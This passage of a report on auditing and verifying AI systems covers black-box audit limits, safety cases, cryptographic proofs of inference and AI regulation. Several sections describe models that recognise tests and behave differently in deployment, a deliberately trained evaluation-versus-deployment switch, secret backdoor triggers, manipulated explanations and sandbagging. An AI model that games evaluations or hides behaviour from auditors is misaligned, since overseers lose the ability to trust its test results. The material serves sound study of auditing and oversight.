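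The programme had three parts: a language and software for models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the required abilities, and that he would most likely have chosen none of the applicants. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

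ARIA then also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

In a plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the software tools and judges international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for verified software, but it did not prove that the helicopter would fly safely. Ammann still wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of the climate or the economy,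 Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to check for consistency instead of correctness.

There are few results yet on the original question. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work at several universities, including a project at Birmingham on certificates like the probabilistic barrier functions above. ARIA highlights one application, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. It is now working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA does not report that any of these tools has a safety certificate.

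The programme is due to end in late 2027. In November 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each system. It had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity funding round. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that world models failed. But it has moved the work towards software, where even the critics agree that proofs are useful, and has left the harder claim about the physical world largely untested.

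## What an outside auditor can establish with different kinds of access

Proofs about a model usually start from something only its developer has, such as the weights, training records or surrounding code. Outside auditors of commercial models often have only black-box access. Their tests can bound the failure rate for inputs like the ones they tried, but extending that bound to ordinary use is especially risky if the model can recognise a test.

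### Models that pass the same tests

Suppose two models respond identically in every exchange that a test can include but behave differently elsewhere. Every possible test result then has the same probability for both models, so an auditor cannot tell from the results which model produced them. Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem assumes that the test covers finitely many exchanges, that models can react to cues that accompany tests, and that such a pair of models exists.

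The last assumption nearly implies the conclusion, so the theorem matters only where that assumption is plausible. It can fail for very simple models. If a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds some whole number of thousands between 0 and 100, an auditor can find that number, and so the entire rule, with seven well-chosen queries. Large networks are far more flexible. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording from training, it chose the right label every time. With reworded announcements, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and 458 of those correct labels were "refuse". Such a switch is therefore easy to create on purpose, though this model had mostly learned to recognise particular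 sentences. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces such switches.

A simulation in the same paper shows how tests that all share a cue can miss an unsafe agent. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent. A few tests without guardrails would have revealed the difference, which more tests of the same kind would not have done.

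Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in deployment can diverge:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the amount of information the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in. By the same reasoning, if no method could tell tests from deployment with more than 51 per cent accuracy when both are equally common, no behaviour can be more than 2 percentage points more likely in deployment. Realistic tests therefore offer real protection, but they must be hard for the model, as well as the auditor, to distinguish from deployment.

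Current tests fall well short of that. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each company's series the newest model scored highest. A score of 0.89 implies that, at some cut-off, the model flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real use, so its behaviour could differ greatly between the two. However, these models were asked to make the judgement. During a task, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may not act on its conclusion.

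*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Even if a model cannot recognise tests, random queries can miss a hidden behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that choosing the queries cleverly does not help if the triggers are scattered at random. If one input in a million is a trigger, 10,000 queries of any kind have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting one. But triggers scattered like this would, on average, be just as rare in deployment.

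A trigger can be common in deployment and still impossible for an auditor to find only if someone holds a secret. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x for a function f hidden inside it. Only the holder of a secret key can work backwards from x to a matching π. But an auditor who can compute f doesn't need the key, because they can choose any π, calculate f(π) to get x, and submit the pair. An auditor with the weights might be able to compute f if they recognised it among the model's other computations.

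### Auditing with explanations

Companies that keep their models private may instead explain each decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyzes how much these explanations can help an auditor determine whether a feature, such as an applicant's gender, ever affects the decision. The auditor knows the type of model but not its parameters.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in gender. If gender changes the decision for a share ε of such pairs, about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs are enough to keep the chance of finding no such change below δ. For example, if gender changes the decision for one pair in 1,000, about 3,000 pairs are enough to keep that chance to 5 per cent.

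A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have got the other decision. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding twice their income to their savings, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. Someone with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 80. The nearest successful application has an income of 38, savings of 24 and the same gender. For a linear rule like this one, the changes are always proportional to the weights, so a single query that returns no change in gender proves that gender has no weight for any applicant.

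Other explanations have much weaker guarantees. An anchor is a box around the input within which the decision stays the same. A decision tree can show the path it followed, the series of questions that led to the decision. The table gives worst-case results, where d is the number of features, V is the number of nodes in the tree and c is a constant that depends on d.

| Hidden model | Explanation | Queries needed |
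|---|---|---|
| Any | None | About (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear classifier | Counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear classifier | Anchor | In proportion to d log(2c/ε) |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | In proportion to V |

In the worst case, anchors are no better than no explanations, because a correct box can lie entirely on the far side of the input from the boundary between approval and rejection. In experiments on three standard data sets, typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries. Using paths, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries for a 1,030-node tree trained on credit data, compared with 905 for random testing. Their method treats a feature as influential if it appears on any path, although a tree can test a feature without the result ever changing the decision.

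All these results assume that the company answers honestly. If it answers every query using a different, well-behaved model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to check the explanations before relying on them. Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while testing without explanations for an effect on a share Δ of pairs takes a number proportional to only 1/Δ. An auditor who suspects false explanations is therefore better off ignoring the anchors and testing the decisions directly.

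*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes how a company might lie about the reasons for its model's decisions. A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason, such as their shoes. A company can automate this by making each decision with a discriminatory model, then building a second model that doesn't discriminate but gives the same decision for that one customer, and explaining the second model instead. The customer can confirm that the explanation fits their own case, but not that the same reason would lead to the same decision for anyone else.

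Customers could pool their explanations and look for contradictions, but only if several of them fall within the region that a single explanation covers (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024, *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*). With 30 features spread evenly over their ranges, a box that covers half of each range contains only about one customer in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot audit the explanations of typical modern systems, and that auditors would need more access to the model.

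The decisions can be misleading too. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always manipulate a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, even if the regulator knows what type of model it is. An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can detect manipulation, as long as the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) relaxes this condition by hiding the auditor's queries cryptographically.

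### Explanations that guarantee a decision

An honest explanation can still be wrong about why a model made a decision. Researchers in formal explainability therefore look for explanations that come with a proof. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, call a set S of features an explanation of the decision on input x if

∀x′ ∈ Ω(x): (x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S) ⇒ P(f(x′))

where Ω(x) is the set of permitted changes to x and P says that the decision stays the same. In other words, the features in S are sufficient to fix the decision, whatever values the others take within Ω(x).

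A lender might approve a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debt or a long credit history. For an applicant with all three, high income is sufficient for approval when combined with either of the other two features. High income alone is not, since someone with debts and a short history would still be rejected. An explanation is minimal if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. For an applicant with a low income, debts and a short history, low income is a minimal explanation of the rejection. Debts and a short history together are another, although it is twice as long, because neither feature alone rules out approval.

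To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a verifier fixes those features, lets the others vary and searches for an input that gets a different decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that for neural networks this search is the familiar NP-complete verification problem. The simplest way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features fixed and try to free them one at a time, which takes one verifier call per feature. Testing each feature separately and then freeing every one that passed isn't safe. For the applicant with all three advantages, the lender could ignore either debt or credit history and still approve the loan, but not both.

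FAME avoids this mistake by adding up the most that each freed feature could push the model toward a different decision, using the same linear bounds as α,β-CROWN. If the total is too small to change the decision, it frees the whole group at once. Boumazouza and colleagues used this method to produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The bounds are loose, so an explanation may include pixels it doesn't need. The guarantee also covers only limited changes to the other pixels. For a language model, the features would be the words of the prompt, and an explanation that held for any choice of the other words might have to include nearly the whole prompt.

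Widely used importance scores take much less work but can be misleading. SHAP, one of the best known, is based on Shapley values from game theory. It starts with the average decision over all inputs, reveals the features of the actual input one by one, and records how much each changes the average. It then averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose the lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average approval rate is 0.375. For an applicant with a low income, no debt and a short history, the low income alone is enough for rejection, and no minimal explanation includes the other two features. Yet SHAP gives both of them nonzero scores, +0.08 for no debt and −0.04 for the short history, alongside −0.42 for low income.

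*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a worse case, a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant, meaning it appears in no minimal explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. SHAP measures average influence, and being free of debt does raise an applicant's chances on average. That is reasonable to measure, but an auditor should not treat it as the reason for a particular decision.

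### Access to the weights

An auditor with white-box access does not need the company's explanations. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that serious audits need this access as well as background material such as training data, code and internal test results. The table relates levels of access to the methods covered so far.

| Access | What an auditor can do | Main gap |
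|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Find counterexamples and bound failure rates for a chosen distribution | Other inputs, including any that the model recognises as real use |
| Next-token probabilities as well | Bound the exact chance of a forbidden answer to a given prompt | Long answers and other prompts |
| Weights and activations | Run verifiers, search for failures more efficiently, alter activations and train the model further | Large models are beyond most verifiers |
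| Training data, code and records | Check claims about training, such as differential privacy | The records may be incomplete or false |

An auditor who can train a copy of the model further can also test whether "unlearning" has removed hazardous knowledge or only hidden it.

White-box access also helps with models that recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite several teams, including one at Anthropic, that found directions in a model's activations associated with recognising an evaluation. Suppressing or strengthening these directions changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. If a model behaves worse once an auditor suppresses the direction, the original test results were probably too favourable. If nothing changes, the auditor may have found the wrong direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that detectors trained on activations may respond to a prompt's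 format rather than to the model's recognition of a test.

Imperfect detectors also cause statistical problems. Srivastava's formula for estimating a model's risk in deployment with such a detector becomes very inaccurate when triggers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are triggers that always cause harm, other inputs never do, and the detector correctly classifies 80 per cent of each kind. The formula's estimate of the harm rate on trigger inputs then averages about 5 per cent, although the true rate is 100 per cent, because most of the flagged inputs are false alarms and the formula's correction does not account for their number.

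Some hidden behaviours may be undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights.

### Showing which model is running

After an auditor has thoroughly examined and approved a model, users still need to know that the company is running that model rather than a cheaper or less careful one. Publishing the weights would let outsiders check this if they could reproduce the outputs, but most companies want to keep their weights secret.

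A company can commit to a model by publishing a short string calculated from its weights, called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a given output came from the committed weights. In general, such a proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret w that passes a stated check P(x, w), where x is public, and reveals nothing else about w. Here w is the weights, x contains the input, the output and the commitment, and P runs the model and compares the results. Someone without suitable weights has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

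*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. Its system proves that a company calculated its explanation with LIME, a standard method that fits a simple linear model to the company's decisions on random inputs near the customer's. The customer helps to choose the random numbers, so the company can't pick inputs that make it look good. For small networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The company has to explain the same model that it uses for decisions, which prevents the bouncer's trick but doesn't make LIME's explanations more accurate.

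Proofs for language models take much longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. It also reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 986 seconds to produce commitments and 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-13B. Repeating both zkLLM steps for each token of a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 and 18 days, respectively. These totals are probably too high, because a commitment to the weights can be reused and a transformer can process every position of a finished reply in a single run.

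More recent figures are lower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. The proof is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, needs 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, each on a text of 512 tokens. These times count only the operations that the proof covers. For models with just over a billion parameters, softmax takes more than half of the time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets many machines work at once. Its proofs take about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for networks that represent each token with up to 768 numbers, while large language models use several thousand.

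Checking only part of the computation takes less computation than checking all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along one path through the network, together with the weights involved. The user checks that they are consistent. For Llama-2-7B, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network, and every check reveals some of the weights.

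With secure hardware, an auditor does not need a proof of each calculation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for Llama-3.1 in which the auditor and the developer load the model, the tests and the test software into a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. The hardware signs a statement of what it ran and the results. The statement goes into a public register, where users can check that they are using the model that passed. Neither side has to show the other its model or test questions.

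| Method | Example | Cost | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Proof of selected operations | Model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | The same, and the operations left out |
| Check of one path | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds, and 3.4 megabytes per proof | The same, and the parts that nobody checked |
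| Attested hardware | Llama-3.1 | The run itself, inside protected hardware | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering |

Hardware is the most practical choice for large models, but the company being audited may own the machine, which gives it the best opportunity to tamper with the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on the company's honesty, but they usually work with whole numbers, so the proof may apply only to a rounded version of the model. With either method, the company also has to commit to the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings, because changing any of these can change the answers.

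A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every one of these identity checks, because the same weights produce its behaviour in tests and in deployment. A proof about the behaviour itself would help. Yadav and colleagues note that a developer could prove in zero knowledge how far any input can change before a small network's decision changes. That would give outsiders a guarantee based on the weights without disclosing them, though only for networks that verifiers can handle. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* also mentions a 2025 system that proves a model's decisions were fair on the data it received in deployment. A model cannot pass such a check by behaving well only in tests, because the proof covers its real decisions. Extending this to language models would require a checker for harmful answers that is accurate enough to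 rely on and needs little enough computation to run inside a proof.

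## How proofs and weaker evidence enter safety cases, certification and law

People deciding whether to release an AI system usually rely on a mixture of proofs, test results and expert opinion. Safety engineers organise such material into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction have since adopted them.

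A safety case divides one top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A proof might support "the agent cannot change the product's code without a person's approval", while tests support other claims. A reason to doubt any step is called a defeater. The safety case has to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### An argument that a model cannot scheme

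An inability argument infers from tests that a model cannot do something serious harm would require. If it succeeds, nobody has to prove that the model has good aims. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Its top claim was that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

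Let H mean that a misaligned model can cause severe harm, S that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can act on. The argument is then

H ⇒ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is as reliable as the two premises. DeepMind based the first premise on published research and its own analysis of threats. For the second, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, all using tasks meant to stand in for real ones.

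Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case and found problems with both premises (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The first premise relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers point to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents in which nobody hid anything, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But if ordinary checks can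 miss disastrous mistakes, they can presumably also miss sabotage that looks like a mistake.

On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini could not reliably do the particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Suppose an incapable model would certainly fail every test, and a capable one had a 50% chance of failing them all on purpose. Failing every test would then only double the odds that the model is incapable, and adding more tests of the same kind would not raise those odds further.

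Other faults concerned what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or said whether "model" included the tools and software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was supposed to hold for immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind gave no measurable sign that it had expired. Meanwhile, its engineers were working to improve some of the same abilities, such as planning and awareness of context, because they make a model more useful.

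The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They considered it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and could find many of its faults only because DeepMind had published it. Formal proof would not have fixed the second premise, since no current method can show that a model of this size lacks a general ability like stealth. Proof could support a different argument, that verified software blocks certain actions however stealthy the model is.

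### RobotCorp tries to reuse the case

Most companies that use a frontier model did not build it, so they would benefit from a safety case that came with the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tested this idea by role-play. The fictional company RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software, and its safety team tries to build on DeepMind's safety case.

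The case was little help to RobotCorp because DeepMind's claim assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the figure the earlier reviewers used for severe harm. The defeaters that DeepMind and the reviewers found were also still unanswered. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the inability case was really a control case, because it depended on people watching the model.

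The team therefore limited the agent to product development, added monitoring of the code and made the robots better able to cope with harmful code that got through. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a less risky decision to fund more controls and evidence. The new claim would last three months, and a move from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would suspend the agent's right to add code until the team rechecked the claim. Some defeaters remained, including the possibility that an AI could act too fast for any overseer to respond. The exercise had no real evidence, so it shows how such a case might develop but doesn't show that this one would succeed.

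Suppliers of other safety-critical components state the conditions under which their claims hold and what the buyer must do to meet them. Railway engineers call these safety application conditions. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and to publish the model's known failure modes, along with test results tied to an exact version. That would be useful even without a proof, because the buyer would know which assumptions to check.

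### What aviation does with a proof

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Aircraft safety depends on decisions made throughout development as well as on test results. An AI safety case written after training can include little about such decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management, and that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models.

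Aviation certification also accepts formal proof. Manufacturers in Europe and the United States usually certify aircraft software under the DO-178C standard. They write down requirements, show which code implements each one, and test the result, with more demanding checks for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Since 2011, the DO-333 supplement has allowed them to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must justify the claim that their method is sound and list the assumptions behind it. They must also run some tests on the actual computer, which can reveal errors in components that weren't thought to be part of the trusted base, such as a faulty compiler.

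Such proofs have been practical since at least 2003, when a program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of a class of errors that includes division by zero.

Neural networks do not fit this process well. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Tests that run every line of the program also show little, because a network runs the same lines of code for almost every input. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published separate guidance, most recently in 2024, for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The developer defines an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system will operate. The developer then has to show that the training and test data represent that domain, that good test results will carry over to new data, and that the network is stable, meaning that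 small changes in its inputs do not cause large changes in its output.

A verifier can prove that a network is stable throughout a region of inputs, rather than only testing selected points. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried this in a 2023 project on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. But a proof cannot replace evidence about the data or show that the chosen domain matches the conditions the aircraft will meet. This approach would suit the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, though it suits a chatbot less well because a chatbot's domain is whatever people type. EASA's guidance is not yet binding, although the agency began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

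### What the law asks for

AI law has no equivalent of DO-333. The main duties on developers of general-purpose models concern documents, risk assessments and reports of incidents.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main documents | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Technical file for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, public summary of training data | Not required by the Act itself |
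| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet the Act's duties for the most capable models | Safety framework and a report on each model | Expected, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Not required |

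Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These extra duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses like these and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

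The code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it has to justify in each model report why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A proof could support such a justification, and its list of assumptions would supply many of the conditions. The code's examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. But neither the code nor any of the laws in the table treats a developer with a proof more leniently than one with good tests.

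California's law gives developers a reason to word their claims carefully. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A company that proved its agent software never opens a forbidden file, and then announced that the model was provably safe, might have trouble relying on that exception. The laws also define some terms that developers have left vague. Barrett and colleagues point out in their review of DeepMind's safety case that New York's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage.

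### Capping how far AI exceeds people

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

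An agreement like this needs a quantity that everyone can measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, one first calculates the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction, so a cap on capability is a floor on perplexity.

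*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one. Anyone setting such a limit would need to allow for the faster rate, since safety research may not speed up to match.

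Unlike limits on computing power, limits on loss account for companies learning to train better models with the same hardware. But loss is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. Another company could run the same test only if OpenAI shared the text. That company could then train on the text, which would lower its model's measured loss.

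Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Loss is measured before that stage, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models. That warning still applies to any rule that ignores later stages, although OpenAI's figures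 suggest that pretraining is not reaching its limits, as Caputo thought it might be.

A simple calculation supports Kaplan's first objection. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one token in a million, and learning it raises the log-probability of each of those tokens by 10. The average loss falls by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice. A developer could also easily game the measure by making the model's probabilities less confident for the test and reversing the change before use. This would usually raise a good model's loss without changing its most likely token. So even a proof that a model's loss is above the agreed floor would not establish what the model can do. A combination of measures would be harder to game, and Pachocki originally envisaged using other measurements alongside loss.

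Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if passing each limit really requires evidence, but it is hard to show that Downes is wrong until someone specifies the evidence and says who will judge it.

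### Checking an agreement between states

A limit that binds only some companies or countries would put them at a disadvantage, so each would need a way to check that the others were complying. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

Such a body would have to confirm that each declared model stays within the limit and also find models that nobody declared. For a declared model, a state could in principle commit to the weights and prove cryptographically that they give a certain loss on texts chosen afterwards, without revealing the weights. Proofs about declared models do not help find undeclared ones, so inspectors would have to look for physical signs such as large purchases of chips, unusual demand for electricity, or unaccounted-for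 computing time in data centres.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspections that protect secrets. In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another had dismantled a warhead. Their engineers developed an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether it matches what the owner declared. The inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged the device, and the owner must be sure that it does not leak the warhead's design. AI inspectors would face the same problem with any hardware that measured a model's training inside its owner's data centre.

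Secrecy also conflicts with transparency inside a single country. Publishing weights would let outsiders rerun a proof, but would also let anyone remove the model's safeguards. Publishing test questions lets developers train on them. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that publishing a loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, provided they describe what they removed and why. Barrett and colleagues recommend similar redactions for safety cases, with trusted reviewers seeing the missing evidence under controlled conditions. A certificate can make this easier, because a company may be able to publish the exact claim and its assumptions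 while showing the proof only to a few inspectors.

### Who answers for each part of a claim

When a system with a valid proof causes harm, the fault must lie in something outside the proof, and it helps to have agreed in advance who was responsible for it. The experience of RobotCorp's team and aviation practice suggest a division of responsibility like this.

| Part of the claim | Who should answer for it | What they should put on record |
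|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company deploying the system, and the person who accepts the risk | The harms the rule is meant to prevent, and those it leaves out |
| Assumptions about the model | Its developer | The exact version, and the conditions in which the claim holds |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | The company deploying the system | Evidence that its own set-up meets those conditions |
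| Proof | Whoever publishes it | The certificate and the program that checks it, so that others can run the check again |
| Later changes | Whoever makes them | Which parts of the claim the change affects, and who has been told |

RobotCorp would be responsible, for instance, if it gave its agent a new tool that bypassed the verified software. The developer would be responsible if it replaced the model without notice and the claim depended on the old version. Current law covers only part of this division of responsibility. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, but not to list the conditions on which a safety claim depends.

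The person who accepts the risk will rarely understand every part of the argument. In the RobotCorp exercise, the decision-maker was to write a statement separating what they could explain themselves from what they took on trust, and why. The statement would also list what they did not understand and whether the decision depended on it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. They consider such understanding more important now that AI can write convincing safety documents, since a company could have a complete safety case that none of its staff understands.

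The best argument that certificates improve accountability is that they make claims specific enough to be shown false. The statement "We tested the model extensively" remains true after almost any accident. But the claim "No sequence of model outputs can make this software open a file outside the folder" is false if the software opens such a file, and an investigator can then find out whether the rule, an assumption or the proof was at fault. Outsiders can also notice a missing assumption before anything goes wrong, as the reviewers did with DeepMind's reliance on oversight.

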